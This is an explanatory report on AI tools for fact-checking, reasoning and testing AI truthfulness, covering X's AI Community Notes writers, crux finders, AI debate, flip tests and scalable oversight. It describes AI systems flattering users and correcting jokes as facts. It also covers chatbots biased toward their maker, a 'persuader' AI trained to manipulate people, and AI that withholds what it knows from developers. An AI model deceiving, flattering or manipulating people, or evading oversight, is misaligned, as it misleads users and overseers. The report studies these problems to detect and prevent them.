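Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. When the researchers sorted raters into groups, left-leaning raters favored the AI notes by a similar amount, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

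Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and more neutral language than the human notes. But raters who criticised a note marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0 and 22.6 per cent), and called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6 against 25.7 per cent). The AI often corrected jokes or opinions as though they were factual claims.

In Li and Bakker's study, 13 per cent of AI notes reached the public, compared with 18 per cent of human notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute, found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of the 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, but 8.9 per cent of human notes. R Street counted every note on the platform, where AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people write about whatever they like. Li and Bakker compared notes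 on the same posts, but their AI usually wrote later, so its notes received fewer ratings. When they used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

By June 2026 one AI system, the Community Writer, was producing 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed. Miller and colleagues, who built it, work for X's parent company, so they have an interest in its success. They report that it used only 22 per cent of raters' effort, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had only AI notes and 30 per cent had only human ones, so AI and human writers each cover posts that the other misses. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived.

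X also has a mixed human-AI system, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). An experienced volunteer flags a post, then AI drafts a note and revises it as people rate it and suggest changes.

### Prediction or human approval

These results are encouraging about AI as a writer of notes, but they are weaker evidence on whether it could replace the raters, as Forethought's faster design requires. The Community Writer already filters its drafts with models trained to predict approval, yet only about 8 to 10 per cent of the posts for which it submitted a note ended up with an approved one. Many of the other notes lacked ratings. R Street, counting only notes with a final verdict, puts the success rate at 88.8 per cent for AI and 68.5 per cent for people.

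That calculation leaves out notes that the algorithm held back because their support was too one-sided. R Street classes 7,040 undecided AI notes as having too few ratings, which implies that the algorithm held back roughly 15,000 others. If those count as failures, the AI success rate falls to about 26 per cent. A system that published notes based on prediction alone would show readers about three rejected or one-sided notes for every note with broad support, unless it predicted much better than these writers did.

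Waiting for people delays the verdict on a note. AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours from writing to verdict, against 6.3 hours for human notes, so having AI write the notes has hardly sped up the decision. In the conversation with Baxter and colleagues, the interviewer mentions an estimate that a post gets half its views in its first 79 minutes. If the remaining views kept halving at that rate, about 4 per cent would still be to come after six hours. Baxter replies that posts popular enough to attract notes circulate for much longer, and that X sends the note to people who engaged with the post before it appeared.

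Notes seem to work once they are published. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Lloyd and colleagues found evidence that notes make misleading posts less believable, and that readers trust notes at least as much as professional fact-checks. Allen and colleagues judged 97 per cent of a sample of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. Almost all of this research concerns notes written by people, so it supports the format more than having AI write them.

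AI writing has also meant that a few accounts write a large share of the corrections. The Columbia Journalism Review reported early on that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the publication Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent. The agreement rule offers some protection, because a biased note should fail to win support from both sides, but it does not guard against bias in the choice of posts. An AI writer that examined one party's claims more closely than the other's would have an unfair effect overall, even if every note it published was fair.

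### Rhetoric highlighting

Most misleading writing contains no plain falsehood for a note to correct, but it can still mislead by quoting selectively, hiding an assumption, or claiming more than a cited study supports. Forethought's highlighter would break a text into explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from the works it cites, and run classifiers trained on different kinds of rhetorical trick. It would then underline only the problems serious enough to merit a reader's attention, with a one-line explanation of each. Writers could run the same tool on a draft before publishing.

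The most common fault of AI note writers on X is correcting posts that need no correction. That is a warning for a highlighter, which would look for much smaller faults in everything a person reads. R Street describes a note that correctly said a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there. People would soon turn off a highlighter that made such mistakes several times a page.

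There is also no agreed list of manipulative sentences to train on. Emotional language, for example, may be fair in an account of a famine. Forethought's *Project ideas* includes a possible test from Tom Davidson, in which researchers would train AI to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Those arguments carry no information about the truth, whatever their tone, so they would be good candidates for a warning.

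The citation checker looks like the most practical place to start. It would check whether a cited paper supports an article's claim and show the two passages side by side, so readers could judge for themselves. It would not need a theory of manipulation.

### Reliability tracking

Pundits who make bold predictions that turn out wrong usually just make new ones. Forethought proposes that AI collect a person's public statements and sort a dated sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. The AI would then compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with events, and the promises with what the person did. A reader might learn that a chief executive is reliable about sales but regularly promises products sooner than the company delivers them.

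Vague claims are hard to score. Forethought's best guess is that the tool should average over the plausible meanings. Suppose a minister says that unemployment "has collapsed" when it has fallen slightly. If the tool gives 70 per cent weight to the reading "has fallen a lot", which is false, and 30 per cent to "has fallen", which is true, the claim scores 0.3. If the minister had plainly said that unemployment had fallen a lot, the claim would have scored zero. This method is fair to people who speak loosely, but it also rewards deliberate vagueness.

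For contested subjects, Forethought suggests labelling the controversy or letting users choose which sources to trust. Letting users choose could weaken the case for the tool, because if each political camp scores speakers against its own favourite sources, a speaker can mislead one camp and still get a perfect score from it. Labelling avoids this problem but leaves the most disputed claims unscored.

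Speakers would also try to game the scores. They could stick to safe, boring statements or delete predictions that turned out wrong, so Forethought proposes tracking who says interesting things and who deletes posts. Speakers could also easily offset one important falsehood with a hundred trivial truths, so the tool would need to weight claims by importance, which requires more judgement.

People with poor reliability scores may sue. Forethought thinks a transparent method, and a clear statement that the score is only that method's output, would probably reduce this risk. Publishing the method would make sense even without the legal risk, because unreliable speakers have reason to attack the tool or promote a rival one. Investors who pay for reliability scores on companies' statements are safer first customers than the general public because the scores can stay private, though private scores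 would put less pressure on the speakers.

### Provenance tracing

A newspaper may cite a report that cites a review that cites one small experiment. Forethought's most ambitious tool would break documents into single claims, follow the citations for each, and infer links the author left out. It would also score each source, checking for conflicts of interest and circular citations. Readers could open a claim to see the whole chain, and other programs could use the data. AI answers without sources would count as weak evidence, which would encourage developers to build systems that cite their sources.

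Errors accumulate along such a chain. If AI judges each link correctly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets every link in a ten-link chain right only 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy per link, this rises to 90 per cent. Forethought acknowledges the problem. Its proposed public database, where people can endorse or object to individual links, would help with widely cited sources. Correcting one link would improve every chain that includes it, though an unnoticed mistake would also affect all of those chains.

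Checking a single link in a chain of sources is much easier than tracing the whole chain, and working systems already do it. The first AI note writer compares its note with the cited page, and the Community Writer compares images in a post with screenshots of its sources. Longer chains usually end with a person who gathered the information firsthand. R Street found that AI notes rely heavily on Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers. Provenance tracing could show how many claims depend on their reporting but could not replace it.

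### What the tools would cost

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Forethought estimates that deciding whether a post needs a note and then writing the note takes about 1,000 tokens, which cost $0.01 to $0.10 with a high-quality model at December 2025 prices. It thinks 100 tokens is probably too few and 10,000 probably too many.

Highlighting needs far more tokens. A person might read 30 pages in an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If each sentence takes five model calls and each call uses 1,000 tokens, the total is 30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000, or 3 million tokens. At a price of *p* dollars per million tokens, an hour of reading costs 3*p* dollars. Forethought's estimates range from about $1 to hundreds of dollars, though it thinks five calls per sentence is probably excessive.

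Few people would pay that much on their own, but if many people read the same text, one analysis can serve them all. For comparison, the table includes Alexander's $8 forecast as a more recent price for a thorough investigation of one question.

| Analysis | Total cost | Cost per reader, 1,000 readers | Cost per reader, 100,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on one post, upper estimate | $0.10 | 0.01 cents | 0.0001 cents |
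| Hour of highlighting, cheapest model | $1 | 0.1 cents | 0.001 cents |
| Hour of highlighting at $10 per million tokens | $30 | 3 cents | 0.03 cents |
| Hour of highlighting at $100 per million tokens | $300 | 30 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Thorough investigation of one question, July 2026 | $8 | 0.8 cents | 0.008 cents |

Forethought estimates that a full assessment of one person's reliability would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. A newspaper could easily afford the upper end of that range, though it would be expensive for one curious reader.

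The estimate for notes leaves out the posts that an AI examines without getting a note displayed, which are most of them. In June 2026, the Community Writer examined about 116,600 posts in the widest of the lists that X supplies and got notes displayed on 946, or one in 123. At Forethought's prices, each displayed note would cost between $1.23 and $12.30. The real cost is probably higher, because the system also searches the web and writes several drafts, which the estimate leaves out.

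The other omission is the time people spend rating notes. R Street found that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each one displayed. It assumes that a rating takes 1.5 minutes and that volunteers' time is worth $15 an hour, so each displayed AI note took 7.6 hours of work, worth $114. Human notes needed 908 ratings for each one displayed, or nearly 23 hours. Cheaper models will not reduce this time much, which is a practical reason to want AI that can predict the raters' verdict, even if its predictions are not yet good enough to decide which notes to publish.

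Sharing the cost of checking also works only for text that many people see, such as newspapers, speeches and popular posts. A chatbot's answer to a private question may have only one reader, who would have to pay for the whole check. As people get more of their information from chatbots, a larger share of what they read will be expensive to check independently.

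## The case for AI that helps people argue and decide

Two people can agree on the facts and still argue for hours because each is attacking a claim the other never made. According to *Hackathon categories*, this is the common pattern, and neither side gets to the assumptions behind their different conclusions. People also mislead themselves by holding contradictory beliefs or deciding in a hurry. Several of the lists therefore propose assistants that help people reason but leave the conclusions to them.

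In its January 2026 sketches of decision tools, Forethought blames bad decisions largely on pressure and scarce attention, for example when someone signs a contract without reading the small print or a government adopts a policy without asking how it will change incentives. Todd argues that making the hard judgement calls about AI even slightly better would be very valuable in almost any future.

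Using such an assistant also requires less trust than using a forecasting bot. People can judge for themselves whether two of their own statements conflict when they see them side by side, but if a bot tells them an event has a 7 per cent chance, they must either believe it or repeat its work. This should make the tools easier to offer to both sides of a political dispute, though an assistant can still steer people through its choice of questions. Forethought admits that tools closely related to its own could manipulate or constrain people's choices.

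### Finding what people really disagree about

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. *Hackathon categories* proposes a "crux finder", an AI that first interviews two people separately. It drafts a summary of where they differ, suggests what might explain the difference, and drops explanations that don't fit what they told it. It then takes the draft back to each of them, records their objections and revises it. *Hackathon categories* suggests repeating this and checking whether the summary stabilizes after two or three rounds.

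Suppose two councillors disagree about closing a shopping street to cars. Asha says it would ruin the shops, and Ben says the traffic is unhealthy. The AI drafts two explanations: Ben may care less about the shops, or he may expect customers to keep coming. Ben rejects the first because he thinks the shops would gain from more pedestrians. Asha says she would support the closure if most customers already came on foot or by bus, and Ben says he would oppose it if most of them drove. How customers travel is therefore a crux for both, and a survey could settle it in a week. If Ben had said that clean air mattered more than any number of shops, the AI would have found a difference in values, which a survey cannot resolve.

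The document also suggests having AI predict further disagreements between two people, or analyse public disputes from articles and social media. It warns that public disputes are harder to analyse because some people make convenient claims they don't believe.

Recent evidence favours interviewing people over guessing. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which questions would divide their own forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus. The predictions matched the real divisions less often than a random shuffle of the same questions would have. For example, a model predicted that its forecasts of a possible bankruptcy at Frontier Airlines would divide over whether the airline would keep enough cash. One actual point of division was the airline's score on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk.

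Reading one finished forecast identified cruxes better than predicting them in advance, but still missed many. The researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions require comparing many forecasts, but they also used that method to score the other two, so it could not have scored worse than them. They used fairly small models, and two runs of one model may disagree for different reasons than two people do. Even so, the result is discouraging for a tool that predicts disagreements from the topic alone.

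Reber and colleagues also mention CruxBench, a test by Dai and colleagues that scores a proposed crux by how far a prediction market moves once the answer is known. The best model scored 0.016 bits (a fair coin toss carries one bit), compared with 0.007 for a method that picked the moment at random.

### Taking an argument apart

*Hackathon categories* also proposes an "argument parser", which would divide a text into assumptions, evidence, inferences and conclusions and show how they connect. For example, in the sentence "Our rivals are training bigger models, so we should not delay for safety tests", the first clause is the evidence and the second is the conclusion. The inference depends on at least two unstated assumptions: that the tests would last long enough for the rivals to pull ahead, and that falling behind would be worse than releasing an unsafe system. A reader who had accepted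 the argument might doubt both assumptions on seeing them written out.

Rhetoric highlighting would mark only the misleading parts of a text, whereas a parser would treat honest and dishonest writing alike. The document proposes that the parser flag ambiguous text, since a parser that confidently supplies an assumption the writer never made will start a new misunderstanding. An advanced version would also detect when a word changes its meaning partway through an argument, or when an argument assumes its conclusion.

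The "honest friend" would critique the user's own writing. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, meaning they tend to say what the user seems to want to hear. People can get harsher comments by pretending that an enemy wrote the text, but many don't know this trick and few enjoy reading the result. The honest friend would first prompt a model for the most damaging criticisms. A second model, playing a sympathetic but frank friend, would then explain them and suggest improvements. For example, if the critic called a grant application hopeless because it relied on engineers nobody had hired, the friend might suggest explaining the hiring plan on the first page.

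A model can find fault with anything when told to, so the document suggests that models first discuss how serious each criticism is. The friendly stage carries the opposite risk, because a sycophantic model could present a fatal objection as a minor suggestion.

### Opponents, contradictions and biases

In his January 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden suggests training AI to pass "ideological Turing tests". To pass, the AI must describe a political or moral view well enough that people who hold it accept the description as their own. A user could then find out how an opponent would answer an argument before making it in public.

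Finnveden would also let an AI search much of a person's writing for contradictions. Suppose someone has put the chance that AI escapes human control by 2040 at 10 per cent, and elsewhere put the chance that it escapes and kills millions by then at 15 per cent. The second event can't happen without the first, so it can't be more likely. An AI can point this out without taking a position on the danger. But the contradiction doesn't show which number to change, and the user may abandon the better estimate. The AI would also look for double standards, such as demanding strong evidence for unwelcome claims and accepting weak evidence for welcome ones.

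Other prompts would counter well-known biases. The first number people hear tends to pull their estimates towards it, so the AI would supply a second number that pulls the other way. When vivid cases dominate someone's thinking, it would provide typical ones. For people attached to the way things are, Finnveden suggests the reversal test. Someone who opposes raising a tax would have to say whether they want to lower it. If they reject both changes, they need a reason to think the present rate is the best. Finnveden adds that researchers should test whether these methods help people answer difficult questions.

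### Coaches and checkers

Todd mentions an AI "decision coach" or consultant in one sentence and does not describe how it would work. The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship call is just as brief and mentions AI tools that might help people make decisions they stand behind.

In Forethought's later sketch of these tools, the coach would mostly listen, ask questions, and help users separate what they want from what they think they ought to want. The checker, or "guardian angel", would run alongside email and other software, looking for legal, financial or personal risks and for signs that the user was tired or rushed. Depending on the danger, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue or give a full warning. One suggested starting point is a plug-in that catches angry emails before the user sends them. Forethought also describes a briefing tool that would set out the options, the people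 with a stake in the decision and the main uncertainties, then redo the analysis whenever the user changed an assumption.

Forethought worries that the people who would gain most from a coach may be the least willing to try one, and that these may include leaders in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots affect everyone. Organisations could get around this by requiring a checker instead, as a bank could for large trades, whether or not its traders think they need help. Like a rhetoric highlighter, the checker would have to be reliable enough that people did not switch it off.

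A single developer built Squaretable, one of three winners at the hackathon, in about eight hours. An AI suggests the options, the factors that matter and a value for each, and the program calculates a weighted sum. Suppose a user choosing a job gives pay a weight of 3 and interest a weight of 5. A job with 8 for pay and 5 for interest scores 3 × 8 + 5 × 5 = 49, and one with 5 for pay and 7 for interest scores 50. If the AI had given the second job 6 for interest, that job would have scored 45 and ranked below the first. The ranking therefore depends on the AI's guesses, and according to Manifund, the developer did not seem to think they were very good.

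A few others of the nine projects judged came close to ideas in this family. Symphronesis, another winner, marked the passages in a LessWrong post that commenters disputed. Tilman Bayer used AI to find shared cruxes in a New York Times column where a conservative and a liberal debate each week. His results held up in informal checks, but the organisers doubted that the idea would reach many people. Oliver Habryka wrote instructions that made GPT-4.5 argue back. These projects show that prototypes have become easy to build. In his opening speech, Stuhlmüller asked how anyone could tell whether a tool improved people's thinking or was just a fun interface to play with, and a one-day event was too short to find out.

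### Learning how people are misled

In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes experiments to test which arguments, and which ways of talking with AI, lead people towards the truth. He expects results to differ by subject. A method that helps people find a flaw in code may not help them predict the effects of an AI deal between the United States and China, where the evidence is vaguer and political loyalties are stronger.

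His main example comes from Tom Davidson's *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). Davidson would first train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements that researchers know to be true or false, using manipulation wherever it works. An "analyser" AI would study the conversations and describe the techniques in terms people can understand. Researchers would then train simpler "detector" AIs to recognise those techniques and warn people about them. The persuader would try again on people who had a detector, which would push it to invent new techniques, and the cycle would continue until the persuader stopped finding any. Davidson would repeat all this for each new generation of AI, keep the persuader in a secure environment, and release only the detectors.

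Davidson calls a persuasion technique symmetric if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. Suppose half of all statements are true. If a technique convinces 60 per cent of people when the statement is true and 55 per cent when it is false, then 52 per cent of the people it convinces (60 ÷ 115) end up with a true belief. If it convinces only 15 per cent when the statement is false, that share rises to 80 per cent. Developers could train AI advisers to prefer asymmetric techniques, such as step-by-step deduction.

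Davidson does not expect the plan to work for superintelligent AI, because people may be unable to understand its techniques. Trials with people are also slow, and a detector that analyses what an AI says could miss manipulation by omission, such as a chatbot never mentioning anything good about a particular group. The research could also do harm if the techniques leaked before the defences were ready. He thinks the benefits could be fairly large or very small, and that only experiments will show which.

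Some researchers now vary an AI's behaviour in much this way. Costello and colleagues had found that conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) tests why by comparing versions of the AI, including one that must persuade without evidence and one that must inform without trying to persuade. It also has some participants rate their belief before they explain their evidence. Participants in the original experiment explained their evidence first, which may have raised their initial rating and exaggerated the later fall. Davidson's plan would require true statements as well as false ones, because a technique that makes people doubt everything would score very well in a test of mostly false beliefs.

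### Agreement without accuracy

A tool can bring people together without bringing them closer to the truth. Suppose two people put the chance of a strike at 20 and 60 per cent, and no strike happens. Their average squared error is 0.20. If they agree on 40 per cent, it falls to 0.16, but if the more persuasive one wins the other over to 60 per cent, it rises to 0.36. In general,

average squared error = (average estimate − outcome)² + variance of the estimates

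Agreement reduces the variance to zero, but it may move the average estimate in either direction.

Most of the evidence on AI mediation concerns agreement. The Habermas Machine, developed by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, is the tested tool most similar to the crux finder. It drafts a group statement from people's written opinions, collects their criticisms and revises the draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that it was better than human mediators at finding common ground and that groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. These results favour the tool if the aim is a policy people can accept, but approval and division don't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

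In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 47.3 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator ended without a deal, compared with 54.2 per cent with no mediator and 58.0 per cent with a human one. Each group had only 50 to 59 disputes, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the AI calmed people down is stronger, since negative emotion fell significantly after its messages but not after a human mediator's. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students prepared with an AI or human mediator for a simulated quarrel between roommates, then reported how confident and well prepared they felt. These self-reports are even further from measuring accuracy than the first study's results.

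To measure accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on Covid-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, argued opposite sides over three rounds and answered questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, and sceptics and non-sceptics both gained about 7 points. In other sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a side chosen at random, and accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

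The single adviser's results show how easily it could move people in either direction:

| Person's first answer | Right at the end, if the adviser argued for the truth | Right at the end, if the adviser argued for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| Wrong | 74.7% | 18.9% |

When the adviser argued for the truth, it persuaded about three-quarters of the people who had been wrong, and when it argued for the falsehood, it persuaded half of those who had been right. In Davidson's terms, its persuasion was only mildly asymmetric.

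This adviser's side was chosen at random, so it was much less reliable than an ordinary chatbot is meant to be. Across all sessions, people finished with the right answer 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37 per cent when it did not. If those rates held, a single adviser that was right about 70 per cent of the time would have matched the debate, and a more accurate one would have beaten it. Debate is therefore most valuable when the adviser may be unreliable or dishonest.

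People's confidence was also more realistic after the debate than after hearing a single adviser. Their Brier score was 0.231 rather than 0.335 (lower is better), though this was only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent.

A debater has to defend its side even when that side is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes an alternative that works more like a crux finder. Two AI advisers both try to find the right answer, identify the step they disagree on at each turn, and may change their answers. Neither adviser has to defend a falsehood, but if both make the same mistake, no one is required to keep arguing against it.

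That risk seems real, because AI systems may gain little from talking to each other. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), discussion made groups of three people more accurate, while the majority answer in groups of three AI models only improved from 78.0 to 78.5 per cent correct. The people knew different things, and their confidence helped indicate who was right. In 20 of the 28 cases where a very confident member disagreed with the other two, that member was right. *Hackathon categories* suggests testing crux finders cheaply on AI models that play people who disagree, but such a test could miss the main benefit of bringing people together.

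When people rely on a single adviser, their accuracy depends on knowing when to believe it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was right, people who trusted chatbots were more likely to agree with it and so to be right themselves, while people who thought the question was hard for a chatbot often rejected good answers. When a chatbot is wrong, the same trust leads people into error. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which students and other adults learned from feedback to match their trust to an assistant's accuracy. But feedback may come too late to help with the questions that most concern the lists' authors, such as how risky a new AI system is.

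Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates while imitating people with various backgrounds and beliefs. These models were right 78.5 per cent of the time, more often than the human judges. Forethought wants people to keep making the decisions even if AI is more accurate, because it fears that handing them all to AI would gradually leave humanity without power.

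## The case for truthful AI systems and outside checks on them

Forecasting bots, fact-checkers and crux finders all run on general AI models, most of which come from a few companies. If a model tends to be biased towards its maker, a fact-checker built on it will probably have the same bias, and a second tool built on the same model may miss it. Two tools that each get 10 per cent of claims wrong will both be wrong about only 1 per cent of claims if their mistakes are independent. If their mistakes come from a shared model, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased, a co-author replied that tests for bias and flattery could be a foundation for some of the other tools.

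The wider argument is that people will soon get most of their information through AI systems, though they don't yet. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the US broadcaster NPR, cites a survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 42 per cent of those users searched for information with them, or about one adult in five. The share is smaller for elections. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, reports that 8 per cent of 5,273 American adults looked to chatbots for information about that year's elections. But 71 per cent of this group used them to check whether something they had heard elsewhere was true, so they already use general chatbots for fact-checking, regardless of whether anyone has tested the chatbots for it.

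A company's own assurances are weak evidence that its chatbot deserves this trust. Forethought's *Design sketches* says that AI companies may earn more by keeping users engaged than by helping them, and might eventually try to influence users' opinions, as advertisers do. Public tests would give developers a better target and warn people about manipulation. They would also help people choose between systems, though Forethought expects few to look up the scores themselves and would write mainly for journalists and others whose advice spreads.

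### Truthfulness and honesty

Societies restrain human lying with social norms and with laws against fraud, perjury and defamation. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, argues that differences between people and machines make it possible to hold AI to more precise standards and raise them over time.

An honest system says what it believes, while a truthful one avoids saying what is false. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as the standard. Suppose a drug company trains its chatbot only on favourable studies, until the chatbot believes that a harmful drug is safe. The chatbot is then honest when it recommends the drug. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and a rule that required only honesty would reward it. A truthfulness rule also doesn't require the judge to establish what a machine believes, but its disadvantage is that somebody has to decide what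 is true.

Because no system can avoid every falsehood, *Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The line can be hard to draw. On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), the fake pollster had appeared in AI answers about 15 election races. The New York Times and other organisations that collect polls had also used the numbers, so a chatbot that cited them in early October was wrong but perhaps not negligent. Citing them in November without a warning would be negligent. Arguably, a new firm with no track record deserved a warning from the start.

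True statements can also mislead. Evans and colleagues hope follow-up questions would help. A user could ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, and a truthful system could not falsely say no.

The paper describes two jobs for outside institutions. Certification means testing a system before release and approving it if it is truthful enough. Adjudication means ruling, after release, on whether a particular statement broke the truthfulness standard. Neither is enough alone, because a system could be truthful in tests but not in use, and adjudication would miss any falsehood that nobody noticed.

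Later lists kept the testing but largely dropped adjudication. In January 2024 Finnveden suggested developing certification methods or starting an organisation to run the tests. By 2025 the lists had mostly stopped proposing policy, and *Hackathon categories* and the *Design sketches* replaced the pass mark with scores that anyone can publish without legal powers. They also widened the subject from falsehoods to "epistemic virtue", which includes clarity, calibration and resistance to flattery. Forethought's reason is that factual accuracy may become a solved problem as models improve. Scores are much easier to introduce than a certification system, but a bad score hurts a company only if its customers care.

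### Tests that change one detail

A "flip test" asks the same question twice with one detail changed. To look for bias towards a chatbot's maker, a tester might write 200 short accounts of safety incidents at an AI company and ask whether each was serious enough to report to a regulator. The tester would name the maker in one version and a rival in the other. These are invented results:

| | Serious when the rival is named | Not serious when the rival is named |
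|---|---|---|
| Serious when the maker is named | 90 | 10 |
| Not serious when the maker is named | 34 | 66 |

The chatbot calls 124 incidents serious when they happen at the rival (62 per cent) and 100 when they happen at its maker (50 per cent), a bias of 12 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester looks at the 44 incidents where the answer changed. A chatbot that was inconsistent but fair would be harsher on each company about 22 times. This one was harsher on the rival 34 times and on its maker 10 times, and a split that uneven would come up by chance less than once in 2,000 tests.

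The test cannot show whether the chatbot is too favorable to its maker or too harsh on the rival. It can also mislead if the detail is relevant. If the rival had a worse safety record, a fair judge might read its account with more suspicion, so each description should include all the relevant facts. Political flip tests that attribute one policy to different parties have the same problem, because knowing the party may help predict how it would carry out the policy.

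*Hackathon categories* suggests measuring sycophancy by writing several versions of a question, varying the subtle hints about which answer the user wants. A second AI would then rate how much the answers differ on a scale of 0 to 10, and a website would publish the results. The document also gives reasons against taking up the project, which might only repeat existing research and would require someone to decide how to weigh different kinds of flattery against each other.

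*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses an economic model to show how such tests could be more informative. A person's preferences and beliefs are separate, so someone may want lower taxes and still believe that a tax cut would increase the deficit. A tester who varies the two independently can work out how strongly an AI's advice responds to the facts without changing the facts. In the model, political distortion does most harm when a person's preferences and beliefs point in different directions. A test that used only stereotypical voters, whose beliefs fit their politics, could therefore miss the worst cases.

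In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes that independent evaluators also report how often an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. They would check whether it becomes evasive, changes its tone or chooses different sources on subjects where its developer has a commercial or political interest. His most direct test is slow and expensive, but it measures whether talking with the AI leaves people less well informed. Some people would talk with the AI about a topic and then answer questions on related matters. If they did worse than people who had not talked with it, the AI would probably be misleading them, even if nobody could find a false sentence in the conversation.

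### Calibration and pedantry

A system is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the statements it rates 80 per cent likely turn out to be true. Forethought would test this across many subjects with measures like the Brier score. However, chatbots give most of their answers without a probability, and many of those answers are neither quite true nor quite false.

For such answers, Forethought proposes a "pedantic mode", in which an AI would avoid even ambiguously false statements. To score it, a program would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably find in an answer and check each one against sources. *Hackathon categories* suggests counting a blatant, unambiguous falsehood as one lie and smaller departures from the truth as fractions of a lie, or "microlies".

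For example, a chatbot might tell a voter, "You can register until election day", in a state where that is true for in-person registration but online registration closes two weeks earlier. If the scorer gives 60 per cent weight to the reading that includes online registration, the sentence counts as 0.6 lies, or 600,000 microlies. Adding "in person" reduces the score to zero. Saying that the state has 10 million people when it has 10.1 million might count as only 1,000 microlies. Under this measure, 600 such rounded numbers are as bad as one misleading deadline, which seems wrong because the deadline matters far more to the voter. A useful score would need to account for the consequences of each statement.

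People would rate a small set of statements and explain their ratings, and an AI would then learn to rate others in the same way. Few users would want pedantic answers all the time, so *Hackathon categories* suggests that a system could be pedantic in its hidden reasoning and then give the user a summary in ordinary language. A system could also get a good score by saying almost nothing, so Forethought would separately penalise hedging that hides a commitment and reward answers that are thorough enough for the occasion.

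### What outsiders could verify

Good behaviour on a few thousand test questions is limited evidence of how an AI system will behave on other questions. In his January 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden therefore proposes that companies describe how they trained their systems, so that outsiders can look for possible sources of bias. The training data would reveal the most, but it is valuable and far too large for anyone to read. A company can more easily publish the short "constitution" of principles that guided the training, or explain how it collected and filtered text from the internet. Finnveden also suggests outside auditors and good whistleblower policies for people who doubt the company's account.

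How much people can verify depends on their abilities. A government with its own AI laboratory could repeat the main experiments, or even a whole training run, while most citizens would have to rely on a track record or on someone they trust. Finnveden suggests working out what auditors, opposition parties and foreign allies would each need to check a developer's claims, and then urging them to acquire it.

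Scalable oversight covers methods that let people, usually with AI help, judge AI work they could not judge alone. In one version, an AI would attach a long justification to every answer. If each step were sound, it would hardly matter why the AI had written the justification. Finnveden would ideally like every step to be separately checkable but says this may be infeasible. Spot checks would be a poor substitute when the answer depends on a single step. If one of 50 steps is false, a person who checks ten at random has only a 20 per cent chance of finding it. A second AI assigned to find the weak step could help, as in the debates about Covid-19 claims.

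Researchers can test these methods by "sandwiching" a model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. For example, if a model knows more medicine than laypeople but less than doctors, the laypeople try to get reliable answers from it without expert help, and the doctors then mark the results. Finnveden wants more of these experiments on politically controversial questions, because a method that works on technical problems may fail there.

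A related problem is how to get an AI to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer and reward it for honesty. The Alignment Research Center calls this eliciting latent knowledge. OpenAI's version, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a strong model on the imperfect judgements of a weaker one and measures how far the strong model outperforms the weaker one. If such work succeeded, people could be more sceptical of unsupported AI statements without rejecting well-supported ones. It would also make AI safer, because a system is more dangerous if it knows things that its developers cannot get out of it.

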